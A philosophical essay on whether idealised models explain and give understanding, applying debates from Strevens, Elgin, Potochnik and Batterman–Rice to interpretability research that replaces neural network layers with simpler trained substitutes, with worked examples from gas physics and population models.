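# Idealised Replacement Models as Explanation: Does Successful Intervention Amount to Understanding?

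## What it means to explain a system with a simpler one

An idealised model is a description of a system that its makers use despite knowing it is false in some respects. Physicists work with frictionless planes and gases whose molecules take up no room, and economists work with buyers who never make a mistake. Since the 1980s philosophers of science have argued about how such a model can explain anything. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now face a version of this problem. They replace part of a network with a simpler trained substitute, work out how the substitute does the job, and offer the result as an explanation of the original. To test the explanation, they change something inside the original network and see whether the change has the effect they expected. It is an open question whether passing such a test shows that they understand the network.

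### A frictionless plane and a swapped layer

A block sliding down a frictionless plane tilted at an angle θ accelerates at g sin θ, where g is the acceleration of free fall, about 9.8 metres per second squared. At a tilt of 30 degrees, the block accelerates at 4.9 metres per second squared. Real planes have friction, which reduces the acceleration by g μ cos θ, where μ measures how strongly the two surfaces grip. On a slippery plane (μ = 0.05), the block accelerates at about 4.5, so the frictionless figure is nearly a tenth too high. Someone who has only the false, frictionless model still learns that a steeper plane makes the block accelerate faster and that the block's mass makes no difference, both of which remain true with friction.

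A neural network is a program built from many small units, or neurons, arranged in layers, with each layer processing the output of earlier ones. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, written max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. With ReLU, a neuron with weights 2 and −4 that receives the inputs 3 and 1 has an activation of 2. If the second input rises to 2, the sum drops to −2 and the activation to 0. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights over a very large number of examples until the outputs are good. The range of examples it draws on is called the training distribution.

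That procedure makes networks hard to interpret. Kästner and Crook point out in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that it produces millions or billions of learned values, and that parts of the network take on specialised roles the programmers did not anticipate. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are individual units or patterns across many neurons that respond to one recognisable property of the input, such as the text being in French.

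Suppose a researcher picks one layer of a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text. She records the layer's inputs and outputs over many texts and trains a substitute to give nearly the same outputs. The substitute has many units, but only a few are active on any one text (transcoders are substitutes of this kind). If the units correspond to features, she can read a short explanation from the substitute, such as that one unit responds to French and increases the activity of units that favour French words. When she replaces the layer with the substitute, the network still produces nearly the same text.

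The physicist chose his false assumption himself, so he can state it and calculate how much error it introduces. A fitting procedure determined where the researcher's substitute differs from the layer, so she knows that it differs but not where.

### Idealisation, abstraction and approximation

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg uses "idealisation" to mean deliberately introducing distortion into a scientific theory, such as by setting friction to zero. Abstraction omits detail without introducing anything false, as when a physicist describes a sliding block without mentioning its colour. *Idealization and abstraction* (2021) treats abstractness as a matter of how detailed a description is, and ties idealisation to the idealiser's knowledge and intentions. This knowledge distinguishes idealisation from error. An astronomer who draws planetary orbits as circles is mistaken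 if she thinks they are circles, but is idealising if she knows they are ellipses and draws circles for convenience.

*Approximation and Idealization* (Norton 2012) distinguishes an approximation, which is an inexact description of the target system, from an idealisation, which is another system whose properties describe the target inexactly. "The block accelerates at about 4.5" is an approximation. The frictionless plane is an idealisation because it is a second, imaginary plane with properties of its own that a physicist can study.

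A replacement model is a very clear idealisation by Norton's standard, since the second system really exists and runs on a computer. It is less clearly one by the standard of knowledge and intention. The researcher intends the sparse activity and knows that the original layer does not work that way, but the rest of the mismatch is whatever the fitting procedure failed to remove, which looks more like error than idealisation.

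### Simplify now, correct later

Ernan McMullin gave the best-known defence of idealisation in 1985, under the name "Galilean idealisation". On his account, scientists simplify to make a calculation possible, then justify the simplification by gradually putting the complications back. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, return to one of his examples, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr held the nucleus still, as if it were infinitely heavy, ignored relativity, and assumed that an electron in a stable orbit gives off no radiation, contrary to classical electromagnetism. Physicists knew at the time that these assumptions were not strictly accurate. Yet Bohr could use the model to calculate the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits, and his result was close to the measured value.

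In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added the relativity that Bohr had left out. His version refined Bohr's energy levels and predicted the fine structure of the hydrogen spectrum (the splitting of its lines into close groups). For electrons much slower than light, it reproduced Bohr's results, so those results had not depended on the false assumption about relativity. McMullin had this pattern in mind, and it gives a reason to trust the simple model, at least where the correction stays small. A check like this is necessary because some idealisations fail. Luo and Chua mention Einstein's static universe and the mechanical models of the ether.

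Critics think that this asks too much. Weisberg took the final aim of Galilean idealisation to be a complete representation of the target, and no science has one. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, object to the idea that scientists can simply reverse their idealisations. Scientists usually build a model up from something simple rather than strip down the full situation, and models are less flexible than easy reversal would require. Luo and Chua accept much of this and defend the weaker demand that, to trust a model within some range, scientists must show that it is close to a less idealised one. That second model may still contain many idealisations. Sommerfeld's atom, for example, had a proton with no internal structure.

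The weaker demand seems right for physics, but neural networks pose the opposite problem to the one the critics raised. A complete representation exists, since every weight is stored, and the researcher can restore the original layer at any time. But she learns nothing from this full correction, because it returns her to the network she couldn't read. A correction like Sommerfeld's would help, with a somewhat richer substitute that keeps the original explanation and accounts for part of the remaining mismatch. However, a larger trained substitute may not relate to a smaller one in this way, because it may divide the layer's work differently.

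Galilean idealisation is only one entry in Weisberg's classification. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that idealisation is not a unified concept, and that its three types each need their own justification:

- Galilean idealisation makes a problem tractable, and the modeller expects to remove the distortion as methods improve.
- Minimalist idealisation keeps only the factors that matter most to the phenomenon, with no plan to add the others.
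- Multiple-models idealisation uses several models that cannot all be true, each good for a different purpose, much as forecasters run several models of one storm.

Researchers build a replacement model as a Galilean idealisation, because the original is intractable, and they hope to build better ones later. But they usually draw a minimalist explanation from it, claiming that a handful of features produced the answer and that the rest hardly mattered. It is easy to miss that these are different kinds of idealisation, and that hoping to build a better model is no evidence that the parts left out of this one hardly matter.

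### Predicting, controlling, explaining, understanding

Predictions can rely on correlations that interventions break. A falling barometer, for example, predicts a storm, but pushing its needle down does not cause one. Pushing the needle is an intervention, in which someone sets one variable from outside, lets everything else respond, and attributes any changes that follow to that act.

Intervening on a neural network is unusually easy, because a researcher can pause the computation, overwrite an activation with any number, and let the rest run. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, x), and x is positive in every training example. A substitute that passes x along unchanged will match the neuron on all of those examples, even though it computes a different function. Setting x to −2 reveals the difference, since the neuron then outputs 0 and the substitute outputs −2.

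Being able to control a system is different from being able to explain it. Doctors reliably relieved pain with aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it acts on the body. People can also explain things they cannot control, as astronomers do with exploding stars.

Kästner and Crook give a good example of explaining a network. CLIP was trained to predict which text accompanied a given image on the internet, and researchers found that it classified an apple as a phone when they stuck a label reading "phone" on the fruit. Ordinary reliability testing had not led anyone to expect this. Marking the label as the part of the image that mattered does not explain why it outweighed the fruit. In 2021, Goh and colleagues examined the network's internals and found neurons that respond to both images and written text. Knowing about these neurons lets us explain the mistake and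 expect others like it.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to do this for networks in general. Kästner and Crook compare it with biology. Researchers break a capacity down into smaller functions, look for the parts that carry them out, and test their hypotheses by experiment. Kästner and Crook contrast this with tools such as LIME, which fits a simple linear surrogate to a classifier to show which features of the input mattered for a given decision. LIME helps people judge which of two classifiers is better, but it does not show how either one turns inputs into outputs internally, or how it will behave in new conditions. Kästner and Crook argue that safety depends on knowing this, because no one can test every possible input.

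Understanding is the hardest of the four to define. It is a state of a person, and feeling that one understands is a poor guide to whether one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) cites Frank Keil's finding that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift when they are badly wrong. Philosophers disagree about what understanding adds to having an explanation. Kareem Khalifa thinks it adds very little, because to understand is to know a correct explanation. Bradford Skow replies that someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid and still not understand why it did. Stephen Grimm counters that most of us understand why our eyes water over a chopped onion, though few of us could describe the mechanism. Others tie understanding to an ability, such as a good mechanic's ability to anticipate how a change in one part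 of an engine will affect the others.

Whether successful intervention amounts to understanding depends on what understanding is. If it is the ability to anticipate the effects of changes, a researcher whose interventions keep having the effects she expects has at least some understanding. If it is knowledge of a correct explanation, her successes are only evidence that she has it, and they could mislead her.

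### Does understanding require truth?

A state is factive if a person can be in it only when what they believe is true. Knowledge is factive, because nobody can know that it is raining when it is not. Most philosophers think that understanding why a particular thing happened is factive too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* repeats Duncan Pritchard's example of a man who blames an arsonist for a house fire that faulty wiring caused. The man plainly does not understand why his house burned down.

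The dispute is about larger subjects, where idealisations are used. Linda Zagzebski's example is the belief that objects in a vacuum fall towards the earth at a speed that increases by 32 feet per second every second. This ignores the pull of everything except the earth, so it is not strictly true. She thinks that for most purposes it gives us more understanding than the truth would, because the truth is far too complicated to hold in mind. Elgin argues more generally in *Understanding and The Facts* that science is full of models that are strictly false, and that a factive account of understanding cannot do justice to it.

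Defenders of factivity reply that people take back claims to understand. A student with a bad grade says that she thought she understood the subject but evidently didn't, which would be odd if understanding didn't require truth. Without that requirement, a coherent delusion would also count as understanding. But under the strictest form of factivity, one false belief about a trivial detail would disqualify an expert. Even so, *The truth about better understanding?* defends a strictly factive theory against Elgin's arguments.

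Pritchard has suggested a way to reconcile factivity with idealisation. A physicist who uses the ideal gas law accepts it as a helpful fiction without believing it, so all her beliefs about real gases may be true. This works well for gases because textbooks teach the law as an idealisation and every competent physicist knows which parts are fictional. It is harder to apply to a trained substitute. A researcher can accept the whole substitute as a fiction, but to form true beliefs about the network, she has to know which parts of the substitute describe it accurately.

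Philosophers have proposed three accounts of how a false model might still explain. Michael Strevens holds that idealisations explain by showing which factors make no difference to the outcome, so their falsehood does not undermine the explanation. Elgin and Angela Potochnik think that false assumptions can themselves contribute to understanding. James Woodward holds that a model explains when it can be used to work out correctly what would happen if something were changed. An objection to all three accounts is that what a researcher learns from a substitute may be true only of the substitute.

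## The view that idealisations explain by omitting what makes no difference

Michael Strevens defended this account in his book *Depth* (2008) and in a 2017 paper on how idealisations provide understanding. A difference-maker is a factor whose change or removal would affect whether the phenomenon occurs. Strevens holds that a good explanation contains the difference-makers and nothing else, and that a good idealisation is false only about factors that make no difference. If he is right, a scientist can use a false model without believing anything false about the causes that make a difference.

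### Trimming a causal model

Strevens starts with a full causal explanation of an event and removes whatever the event did not depend on. Weatherson, in *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, describes the starting point as an argument with true premises and the event as its conclusion. The premises state the initial conditions, the laws that connect them to the event, and the fact that nothing interfered. Each step of the argument has to correspond to a real causal step, so inferring a storm from a falling barometer doesn't qualify, however reliable the inference is.

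Weatherson's example is Sam, who is vomiting after eating a carton of raw eggs bought at midday. If we drop the time of purchase, the remaining premises still lead to the vomiting, so the time made no difference and the explanation is better without it. We keep weakening the premises this way as long as they still lead to the outcome through real causal steps. Strevens calls this the kairetic account of explanation.

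Weakening an explanation can go too far, though. "Sam either ate a carton of raw eggs or drank a bottle of vodka" is weaker still, and either would have made Sam sick, but it is a bad explanation. Strevens therefore adds a cohesion condition, which requires that the causal histories an explanation allows form one continuous range. "Suzy threw a brick at the window at between 5 and 30 miles per hour" meets this condition because the throws it allows vary continuously in speed. The explanation of Sam's sickness fails it because there are no intermediate cases between eating the eggs and drinking the vodka.

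So far everything in the explanation is true, and the result is an abstraction. It becomes an idealisation when a scientist puts an irrelevant factor back in with a false value. Strevens, in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, treats this as a way of communicating. A physicist who states that the air does not resist a cannonball is telling other physicists that air resistance is irrelevant to the ball's approximate path. They might take the falsehood for a mistake, so scientists conventionally set the irrelevant factor to zero or infinity where they can. Strevens admits that people sometimes misread this convention, and that scientists almost never have the complete and accurate model that the procedure starts from. He offers the procedure as an account of what makes an idealisation legitimate and doesn't claim that anyone works this way.

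Weatherson applies the account to four petrol stations on one corner that usually charge the same price. An economist would explain this by assuming that customers can learn all four prices at no cost, always prefer to save money, and see no difference between the stations' petrol, so that a station charging more would lose all its customers. None of these assumptions is strictly true. Weatherson takes Strevens to read "no cost" loosely, as we would read "Brazil is triangular", to mean that the cost lies in a small range that includes zero. How wide the range can be depends on the question. A small cost makes no difference to why the prices match, but it matters a great deal to why petrol stations put up such big signs.

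### A gas whose molecules never collide

Boyle's law states that the pressure of a gas at constant temperature is inversely proportional to its volume, so halving the volume doubles the pressure. The standard explanation treats the molecules as points that never hit one another, although in ordinary air each molecule collides with others billions of times a second.

The explanation goes as follows. A cubic box with sides of length L holds N molecules of mass m. Let v be the speed of one molecule in the direction of a particular wall. When it bounces back, it gives the wall a momentum of 2mv. It then travels to the opposite wall and returns, a distance of 2L, so it strikes the first wall once every 2L/v seconds and exerts an average force of mv²/L. Adding up the forces from all N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall, L², gives the pressure:

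P = Nm⟨v²⟩/V

Here ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v² over the molecules and V is the volume, L³. The average depends only on the temperature, so pressure times volume is constant at constant temperature.

The calculation describes molecules crossing the box undisturbed, but because of collisions hardly any do. Collisions change which molecules hit the wall but not the pressure, which depends only on how many molecules hit the wall each second and how fast they are going. In a gas at equilibrium, collisions knock as many molecules off a course towards the wall as onto one, and they leave the average of v² unchanged because they only pass energy around. When two identical molecules collide head-on, for example, they swap velocities, so each carries on much as the other would have. Even with collisions, halving the volume packs twice as many molecules into the space next to the wall, so twice as many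 hit it each second.

Strevens takes the model's infinitely small molecules as a sign that collisions contribute nothing to the explanation of Boyle's law. He applies this to a dilute gas at equilibrium, and both restrictions matter. Collisions bring a disturbed gas to equilibrium, so a model without them could not explain how long that takes.

Comparing gases also provides evidence. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Scientific Models*, the ideal gas law (a more general law that includes Boyle's) works for essentially every gas at atmospheric pressure and room temperature, so xenon follows the same law as nitrogen. The molecules of different gases differ in size and in how strongly they attract one another. If these differences mattered much under ordinary conditions, the gases would follow noticeably different laws.

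### Carbon dioxide in a smaller vessel

The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas in moles, R is a constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. Johannes van der Waals corrected it in 1873 for two of its false assumptions:

P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V²

The constant b allows for the room that the molecules take up, which raises the pressure, and a allows for their attraction to one another, which lowers it. For carbon dioxide, a is about 0.364 Pa m⁶/mol² and b is about 4.27 × 10⁻⁵ m³/mol. One mole at 300 K then gives these pressures:

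| Volume | Ideal gas law | Effect of molecular size | Effect of attraction | Van der Waals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.9 litres | 100.2 kPa | +0.2 kPa | −0.6 kPa | 99.8 kPa |
| 0.249 litres | 10.0 MPa | +2.1 MPa | −5.9 MPa | 6.2 MPa |

The two false assumptions together change the pressure by less than half a per cent in the large vessel, but in the small one the corrected pressure is 38 per cent below the ideal figure. Boyle's law implies that compressing the gas a hundredfold raises its pressure a hundredfold, whereas van der Waals's equation gives only about a 62-fold rise. His equation is also an approximation, but the pressure of real carbon dioxide at this density is also far below 10 MPa.

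The assumptions are equally false in both vessels, so no one can call them harmless without giving the conditions. Even in the large vessel, whether they are harmless depends on what we want to explain. *Idealisations in Economics*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, uses Strevens's example to separate the factors that affect a quantity's exact value from those that affect its rough value. Attraction between molecules is irrelevant to why the pressure is roughly 100 kPa, but highly relevant to why the pressure is 99.8 kPa when the ideal gas law predicts 100.2. The law doesn't specify where it fails, so a physicist has to learn this from measurements or from a better model.

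### Does the false part do any work?

Doyle, Egan and colleagues describe the ideal gas law as arguably the main case in dispute between factive and non-factive accounts of understanding, and they place Strevens between the two. On his account, the scientist's beliefs about the causes are all true, but the idealisation's falsehood still helps her understand by showing what is irrelevant.

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, think even this gives the falsehood too much credit. They ask whether false assumptions have any epistemic value (value for gaining things like truth and understanding) or are merely convenient. They avoid the word "factive" because they see little agreement on its meaning. To show that a false assumption is merely convenient, they first argue that it only makes a calculation easier or a feature more noticeable. They then look for a more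 accurate route to the same conclusion. Finally, they argue that the idealisation leads to the truth only where it approximates that route.

For the ideal gas, they use a derivation from statistical mechanics. Physicists describe a gas by a sum over all its possible states, Z = Σe^(−E/kT), where E is the energy of a state and k is Boltzmann's constant. If the N molecules do not interact, each contributes its own factor proportional to the volume, so Z = Vᴺf(T)ᴺ for some function f. The pressure is kT times the rate at which the logarithm of Z changes with volume, which is NkT/V. This is the ideal gas law. Without the false assumption, the derivation leads to a longer equation:

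PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

The B term covers interactions between pairs of molecules, the C term covers interactions among three, and so on. For the mole of carbon dioxide, van der Waals's equation gives a B/V of about −0.004 in the large vessel and −0.41 in the small one. When the volume is large, the extra terms almost vanish, leaving the ideal gas law. Someone who does this calculation learns that interactions hardly matter in a dilute gas without assuming that there are none.

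One could reply that few people would have noticed this without the simpler model, so the falsehood is valuable as a means to the truth. Sullivan and Khalifa answer with a deliberately silly case, in which people can recognise that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by accepting that gas particles are sentient beings who have banished Einstein. That falsehood leads them to a truth, but it would be odd to call it epistemically valuable. Sullivan and Khalifa add that bias can make things as noticeable as careful inquiry can.

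Sullivan and Khalifa argue convincingly that the explanation itself doesn't need the false part. Their argument is less decisive about what people need to understand, and they claim only to have shifted the burden of proof. They allow that a scientist may need a model she can read before she can understand anything with it. But they distinguish this "legibility", which even a crackpot theory can have, from understanding the phenomenon, and they suspect that people who think idealisations give greater understanding are confusing the two.

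Another of Sullivan and Khalifa's cases is awkward for Strevens. In 1971 Thomas Schelling modelled segregation with two types of people on a grid, each of whom moves to the nearest free space if fewer than 30 per cent of their neighbours are of their own type. The grid ends up segregated. The model leaves out segregation laws, which had a real effect in cities such as Baltimore, so it would be a serious mistake to take their absence as a sign that they made no difference there. Schelling left them out to isolate the effect of people's preferences. Sullivan and Khalifa point out that later models, based on surveys of real people, support the idea that such preferences contribute to segregation. If the evidence had gone the other way, Schelling's model would have given us no reason to think that these preferences were a real cause.

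### When the true and false parts don't come apart

Strevens wrote in *Depth* that idealised models distort only "details that do not matter to the explanatory target". Collin Rice quotes the passage in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* as an example of an approach he opposes, which assumes that we can separate what a model gets right from what it gets wrong, and that the part it gets right provides the explanation. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice argues that our best scientific models typically can't be separated like this. Many idealisations distort the difference-makers themselves, and the distortion runs through the whole model. In his view, these idealisations are justified because they let scientists use mathematical techniques that would otherwise be unavailable.

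The statistical derivation of the ideal gas law shows why this objection is serious. The derivation assumes at the start that molecules do not interact, which is why the partition function Z splits into N separate factors. Every later line depends on this assumption, so deleting it leaves no derivation at all, not even a smaller, true one.

Population genetics has a similar problem. Biologists often ignore genetic drift, the chance variation in how common a gene is from one generation to the next. Their models usually have no number they can set to zero to remove drift, so they assume an infinite population, in which chance averages out. In Strevens's example, half the population has some trait, and the expected share in the next generation is 60 per cent. With 10 individuals, the actual share could easily be far from 60 per cent, and with 1,000 it is almost certain to be close. But in an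 infinite population, infinitely many individuals have the trait and infinitely many lack it, so the model gives no definite share. Strevens therefore takes the pattern that the finite models approach as the population grows and uses it as the idealised model. Biologists use drift-free models to explain why the sickle-cell gene persists where malaria is common. Two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia, but one copy protects against malaria.

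The best reply to Rice is to compare the false model's results with those of a better model, which does not require dividing the false model into true and false parts. Strevens does this with rainbows, though he does not present it as an answer to Rice. The ray theory treats light as lines instead of waves, which is false of light everywhere. For a rainbow of a single colour, it predicts a sharp, infinitely bright upper edge, with complete darkness above and light fading away below. In the nineteenth century George Airy calculated the brightness from the wave theory. His calculation kept the bright edge and the fading, but made the brightness finite, put some light above the edge, and added faint extra bands below, which people do see in good conditions. Interference between waves makes no difference to the features that both theories predict, so the ray theory can explain those features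 but not the extra bands.

Rice also objects that idealisations distort difference-makers. The petrol customers' wish to save money is a difference-maker, and the economist exaggerates it. But the prices would match as long as nearly all the customers went to the cheaper pump, so the exact strength of the wish, which the model gets wrong, makes no difference to whether they match.

These replies depend on having measurements or a better model to check against. Without either, scientists can't tell whether a false assumption is harmless, and Rice's objection stands. Some philosophers, including Rice and Robert Batterman, conclude that such models must explain in a different way.

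### What the view requires of a replacement model

On this view, a substitute explains a neural network's behaviour only if none of its errors makes a difference to that behaviour. The researcher therefore has to specify the behaviour first. Suppose the network gives a French word a score of 5.0 and an English word 3.0, and picks the word with the higher score. With the substitute in place, the scores are 4.6 and 3.3. The network still picks the French word, but the gap between the scores shrinks from 2.0 to 1.3, so the errors matter if the researcher wants to explain the size of the gap but not if she only wants to explain the choice.

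Strevens requires each step of an explanation to correspond to a real causal step, so it is not enough for the substitute to produce the right word. If the explanation is that one of the substitute's units responds to French and favours French words, something in the original network has to respond to French and have that effect. Otherwise the unit is like the barometer. The researcher can read the substitute easily, but this is only legibility in Sullivan and Khalifa's sense.

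She can't rely on Strevens's convention either. A unit that stays at zero works a little like a flag, since it implies that its feature played no part on that text. But the remaining mismatch between the substitute and the layer has no special value such as zero, and nobody chose it to signal anything, so she has to find out by experiment whether it matters. She is better off than the physicist here, because she has the original layer and can measure the mismatch on any text. If the network still picks the French word when she leaves the mismatch out, the mismatch made no difference to that choice on that text. It might make a difference on an unusual text, just as attraction between molecules matters in the small vessel but not in the large one.

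Cohesion is harder to apply. A network might recognise French by its accents in one text and by its common short words in another, and a substitute might use a single unit for both. An explanation that mentions only this unit resembles "eggs or vodka", so Strevens would have to reject it.

Weatherson doubts that the condition works for economics, and his reasons apply here too. He discusses auctions of rights to drill for oil in the Gulf of Mexico, where firms already drilling next door made large profits on average and the others made roughly nothing. Economists explain this with a game between two bidders, only one of whom knows the value of the oil, x, which lies between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy, the informed bidder offers x/2 and the other picks a random bid between 0 and ½. The informed bidder wins with probability x and gains x/2 from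 winning, so its expected profit is x²/2, while the other's is zero. But real firms might bid like this because they are perfectly rational, because they fear that their plans will leak, or because firms that bid differently went out of business. These causes have little in common, yet the game seems to explain the profits whichever is the real one. If so, a unit that merges two ways of recognising French could still help to explain why the network continues a French text in French, though not why it fails when someone types the text without accents.

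## The view that false assumptions can themselves give understanding

On Strevens's account, the false part of an idealisation is harmless because it concerns things that make no difference to what is being explained. Catherine Elgin, Angela Potochnik and Henk de Regt give false assumptions a larger role in understanding. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that scientists can explain with a model that hardly resembles its target. If they are right, a researcher might learn how a neural network works from a substitute that is wrong about much of it.

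### Falsehoods that show something true

In *True Enough*, Elgin (2004) defends what she calls felicitous falsehoods, which are idealisations and other useful fictions that exemplify a feature they share with the facts. Something exemplifies a feature if it has that feature and draws attention to it. A card of paint samples exemplifies the colours of the paints, but not its own size or weight, which customers know have nothing to do with the paint. In her 2017 book of the same name, Elgin holds that an inaccurate model gives understanding only if it exemplifies something real.

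Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, borrows an example from Potochnik about water dripping from a tap. Just before a drop breaks off, the neck of water above it is much longer than it is wide. Physicists treat the neck as a line with no width and ignore gravity. This reduces the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, to a one-dimensional problem they can solve. The solution shows why different liquids dripping in different circumstances all have the same shape at the breaking point.

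Elgin argues that even if someone could do the full calculation, every drop would come out slightly different, so nobody would notice the shape they have in common or see that gravity is irrelevant to it. She therefore thinks Strevens claims too little when he shows that scientists may neglect such details, because in her view they ought to neglect them.

Elgin also disagrees with Potochnik, who says that scientists idealise because nature is complicated and human minds are limited. She compares models to microscopes, which let people see what no one could see before, rather than to glasses, which bring poor eyesight up to normal. In a conference abstract, *Models in Scientific Understanding*, she adds that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealised models to understand the regularities of fluid dynamics.

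This is a good argument for leaving things out, but a weaker one for saying false things. God could note that the neck is so thin that its width hardly affects its shape, which is true and reveals the same pattern. Elgin could reply that physicists cannot get the one-dimensional problem just by omitting something from the full equations, because they have to treat the neck as a line. That seems right, but it only shows that they needed the falsehood to find the pattern, which they can then describe truthfully.

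### Causal patterns and intelligible theories

In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Potochnik argues that idealisation is everywhere in science and that scientists make little effort to correct it. She thinks this is reasonable because they are looking for causal patterns, which are regularities in how one thing depends on another. These patterns may hold only over a limited range and with exceptions.

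One of Elgin's examples, the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, shows what such a pattern looks like. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, the model is:

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = exy − cy

The prey multiply at rate a, and the predators die at rate c. The terms containing xy describe predators eating prey and breeding as a result. Both populations rise and fall, but over time the prey average c/e and the predators average a/b. Fishing removes both kinds of fish, which lowers a and raises c, so less fishing should mean more predators and fewer prey. During the First World War, fishing in the Adriatic fell, and the share of sharks and similar predators in the catch at the port of Fiume rose from about 12 per cent in 1914 to about 36 per cent in 1918. Vito Volterra developed his version of the model to explain this.

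The model gives the prey unlimited food and the predators unlimited appetites, which is false of any real sea, but it still shows how the balance between predators and prey depends on fishing. A biologist studying how disease spreads through the same fish would look for a different causal pattern and use different false assumptions. On Potochnik's view, it would be a mistake to see either model's idealisations as unfinished work, because neither model is an early version of a complete one. Unlike Strevens, she also allows an idealisation to misrepresent a factor that affects the outcome, provided that the factor lies outside the pattern the scientist is studying.

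De Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) is more concerned with the scientist's abilities. For him, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, and the explanation is consistent and fits the observations. A theory is intelligible to someone who can see its characteristic consequences without doing an exact calculation. Someone who finds the kinetic theory of gases intelligible can work out that heating a sealed box of gas makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. This takes skill, so a theory may be intelligible to one scientist and not to another. De Regt doesn't require the theory to be true.

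### Particles on a grid

*Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice 2014) discusses models that leave out or distort nearly all the detail of their targets. Batterman and Rice take the idea of a minimal model from the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld, who describes it as the one that "most economically caricatures the essential physics". Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a computer model of a fluid.

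Each particle in the lattice gas occupies a point on a hexagonal grid and faces in one of six directions. At every tick, it moves one step in that direction. When particles collide and their momenta add up to zero, each turns by 60 degrees. For example, two particles that meet head-on leave in opposite directions along a different line, so their momenta still add up to zero. The program repeats this for thousands of particles over thousands of ticks and averages the results to find how fast the fluid is moving at each place.

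The results look like real fluid flow. When a fluid flows smoothly along a channel, it is fastest in the middle and still at the walls. If each wall is a distance h from the centre, the speed at a distance y from the centre is:

u = u₀(1 − y²/h²)

Here u₀ is the speed in the middle, so halfway to the wall the fluid moves at three quarters of its top speed. The lattice gas reproduces this curve even though its particles all move at one speed and affect one another only when they collide. Water molecules move in three dimensions at many different speeds and attract one another from a distance.

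Most accounts of explanation, including Strevens's, hold that a model explains because it accurately represents the features that matter. Batterman and Rice call these "common features" accounts and think they are wrong about minimal models. In their view, the lattice gas model can explain fluid flow because physicists can show why the details that distinguish it from water, or water from oil, don't matter to the flow.

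Physicists do this with a method called the renormalisation group, which is easiest to explain with a magnet. They picture a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, and replace every block of four with a single magnet that points the way most of the four do. If two point up and two point down, they choose at random. They then shrink the new grid to the old spacing and repeat the process. A grid of 256 magnets becomes one of 64, then 16. Near the temperature at which the material loses its magnetism, this removes the small details and keeps the large-scale behaviour. Eventually the process reaches a fixed point, where repeating it changes nothing. Very different systems can reach the same fixed point, and physicists say that these belong to the same universality class.

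Batterman and Rice argue that reasoning of this kind puts the lattice gas in the same universality class as real fluids. It also identifies the features that members of the class share. Each particle affects only its neighbours (locality), collisions preserve the number of particles and their total momentum (conservation), and the fluid behaves the same way in every direction (symmetry). Batterman and Rice think that an account of why the model explains must not only list these features but also show why the flow requires them, why everything else is irrelevant, and why such different fluids have them in common.

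### Lange's reply

Marc Lange replied in 2015 that Batterman and Rice still rely on common features. If the lattice gas helps to explain water because both belong to one universality class, then belonging to that class is itself a feature they share. He added that, by the same reasoning, water should explain the lattice gas, and no scientist thinks it does. Finally, he saw no reason why an explanation that appeals to symmetry should be incomplete until someone explains the symmetry.

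*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice by arguing that Lange has mistaken what they want to explain. They are asking why many different fluids flow alike, not why the water in one pipe flows as it does. On this reading, neither the water nor the lattice gas explains the other, so there is no asymmetry to account for. The paper accepts that membership of the class may count as a common feature, but argues that membership is explanatory only because physicists can show how the details become irrelevant. Without that demonstration, the match between the lattice gas and a real fluid might be a coincidence.

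Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, doubts that renormalisation can do what Batterman and Rice want because, he says, it shows that the details are irrelevant without showing why. Similarly, the cerebellum appears to be irrelevant to consciousness even though it has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, but knowing this doesn't explain why. Renormalisation alone also can't explain why water has the required symmetry and some liquid crystals lack it. Physicists learned that by studying liquid crystals, whose molecules are often rod-shaped and tend to line up in one direction.

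A short calculation for the channel helps to settle the dispute. Suppose that a steady push adds momentum G every second to each unit of volume. Momentum is conserved, so in steady flow all of it has to leave through the walls. It leaves equally on both sides, so an amount Gy crosses each unit of area at a distance y from the centre. Because particles affect only their neighbours, the rate at which momentum crosses depends on how the speed changes nearby. For gentle flow it is proportional to that change, with a constant μ called the viscosity, and symmetry means that one value of μ serves for every direction. This gives μ du/dy = −Gy, and since the fluid is still at the walls:

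u = G(h² − y²)/2μ

Water and the lattice gas both follow this curve. The details of the particles affect only μ, which changes how fast the fluid moves but not the shape of the curve.

Lange therefore seems right about any particular fluid. Conservation, locality and symmetry explain the shape of the flow in water, and water really has these features, though it has little else in common with the lattice gas. An earlier lattice gas supports this. It failed to reproduce the fluid equations because its square grid had too little symmetry, which left some directions special even on a large scale. Batterman and Rice are right that someone who wants to know why water and oil flow alike has to learn that their molecular differences affect only μ, but even that answer depends on the three shared features.

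### What rules out phlogiston?

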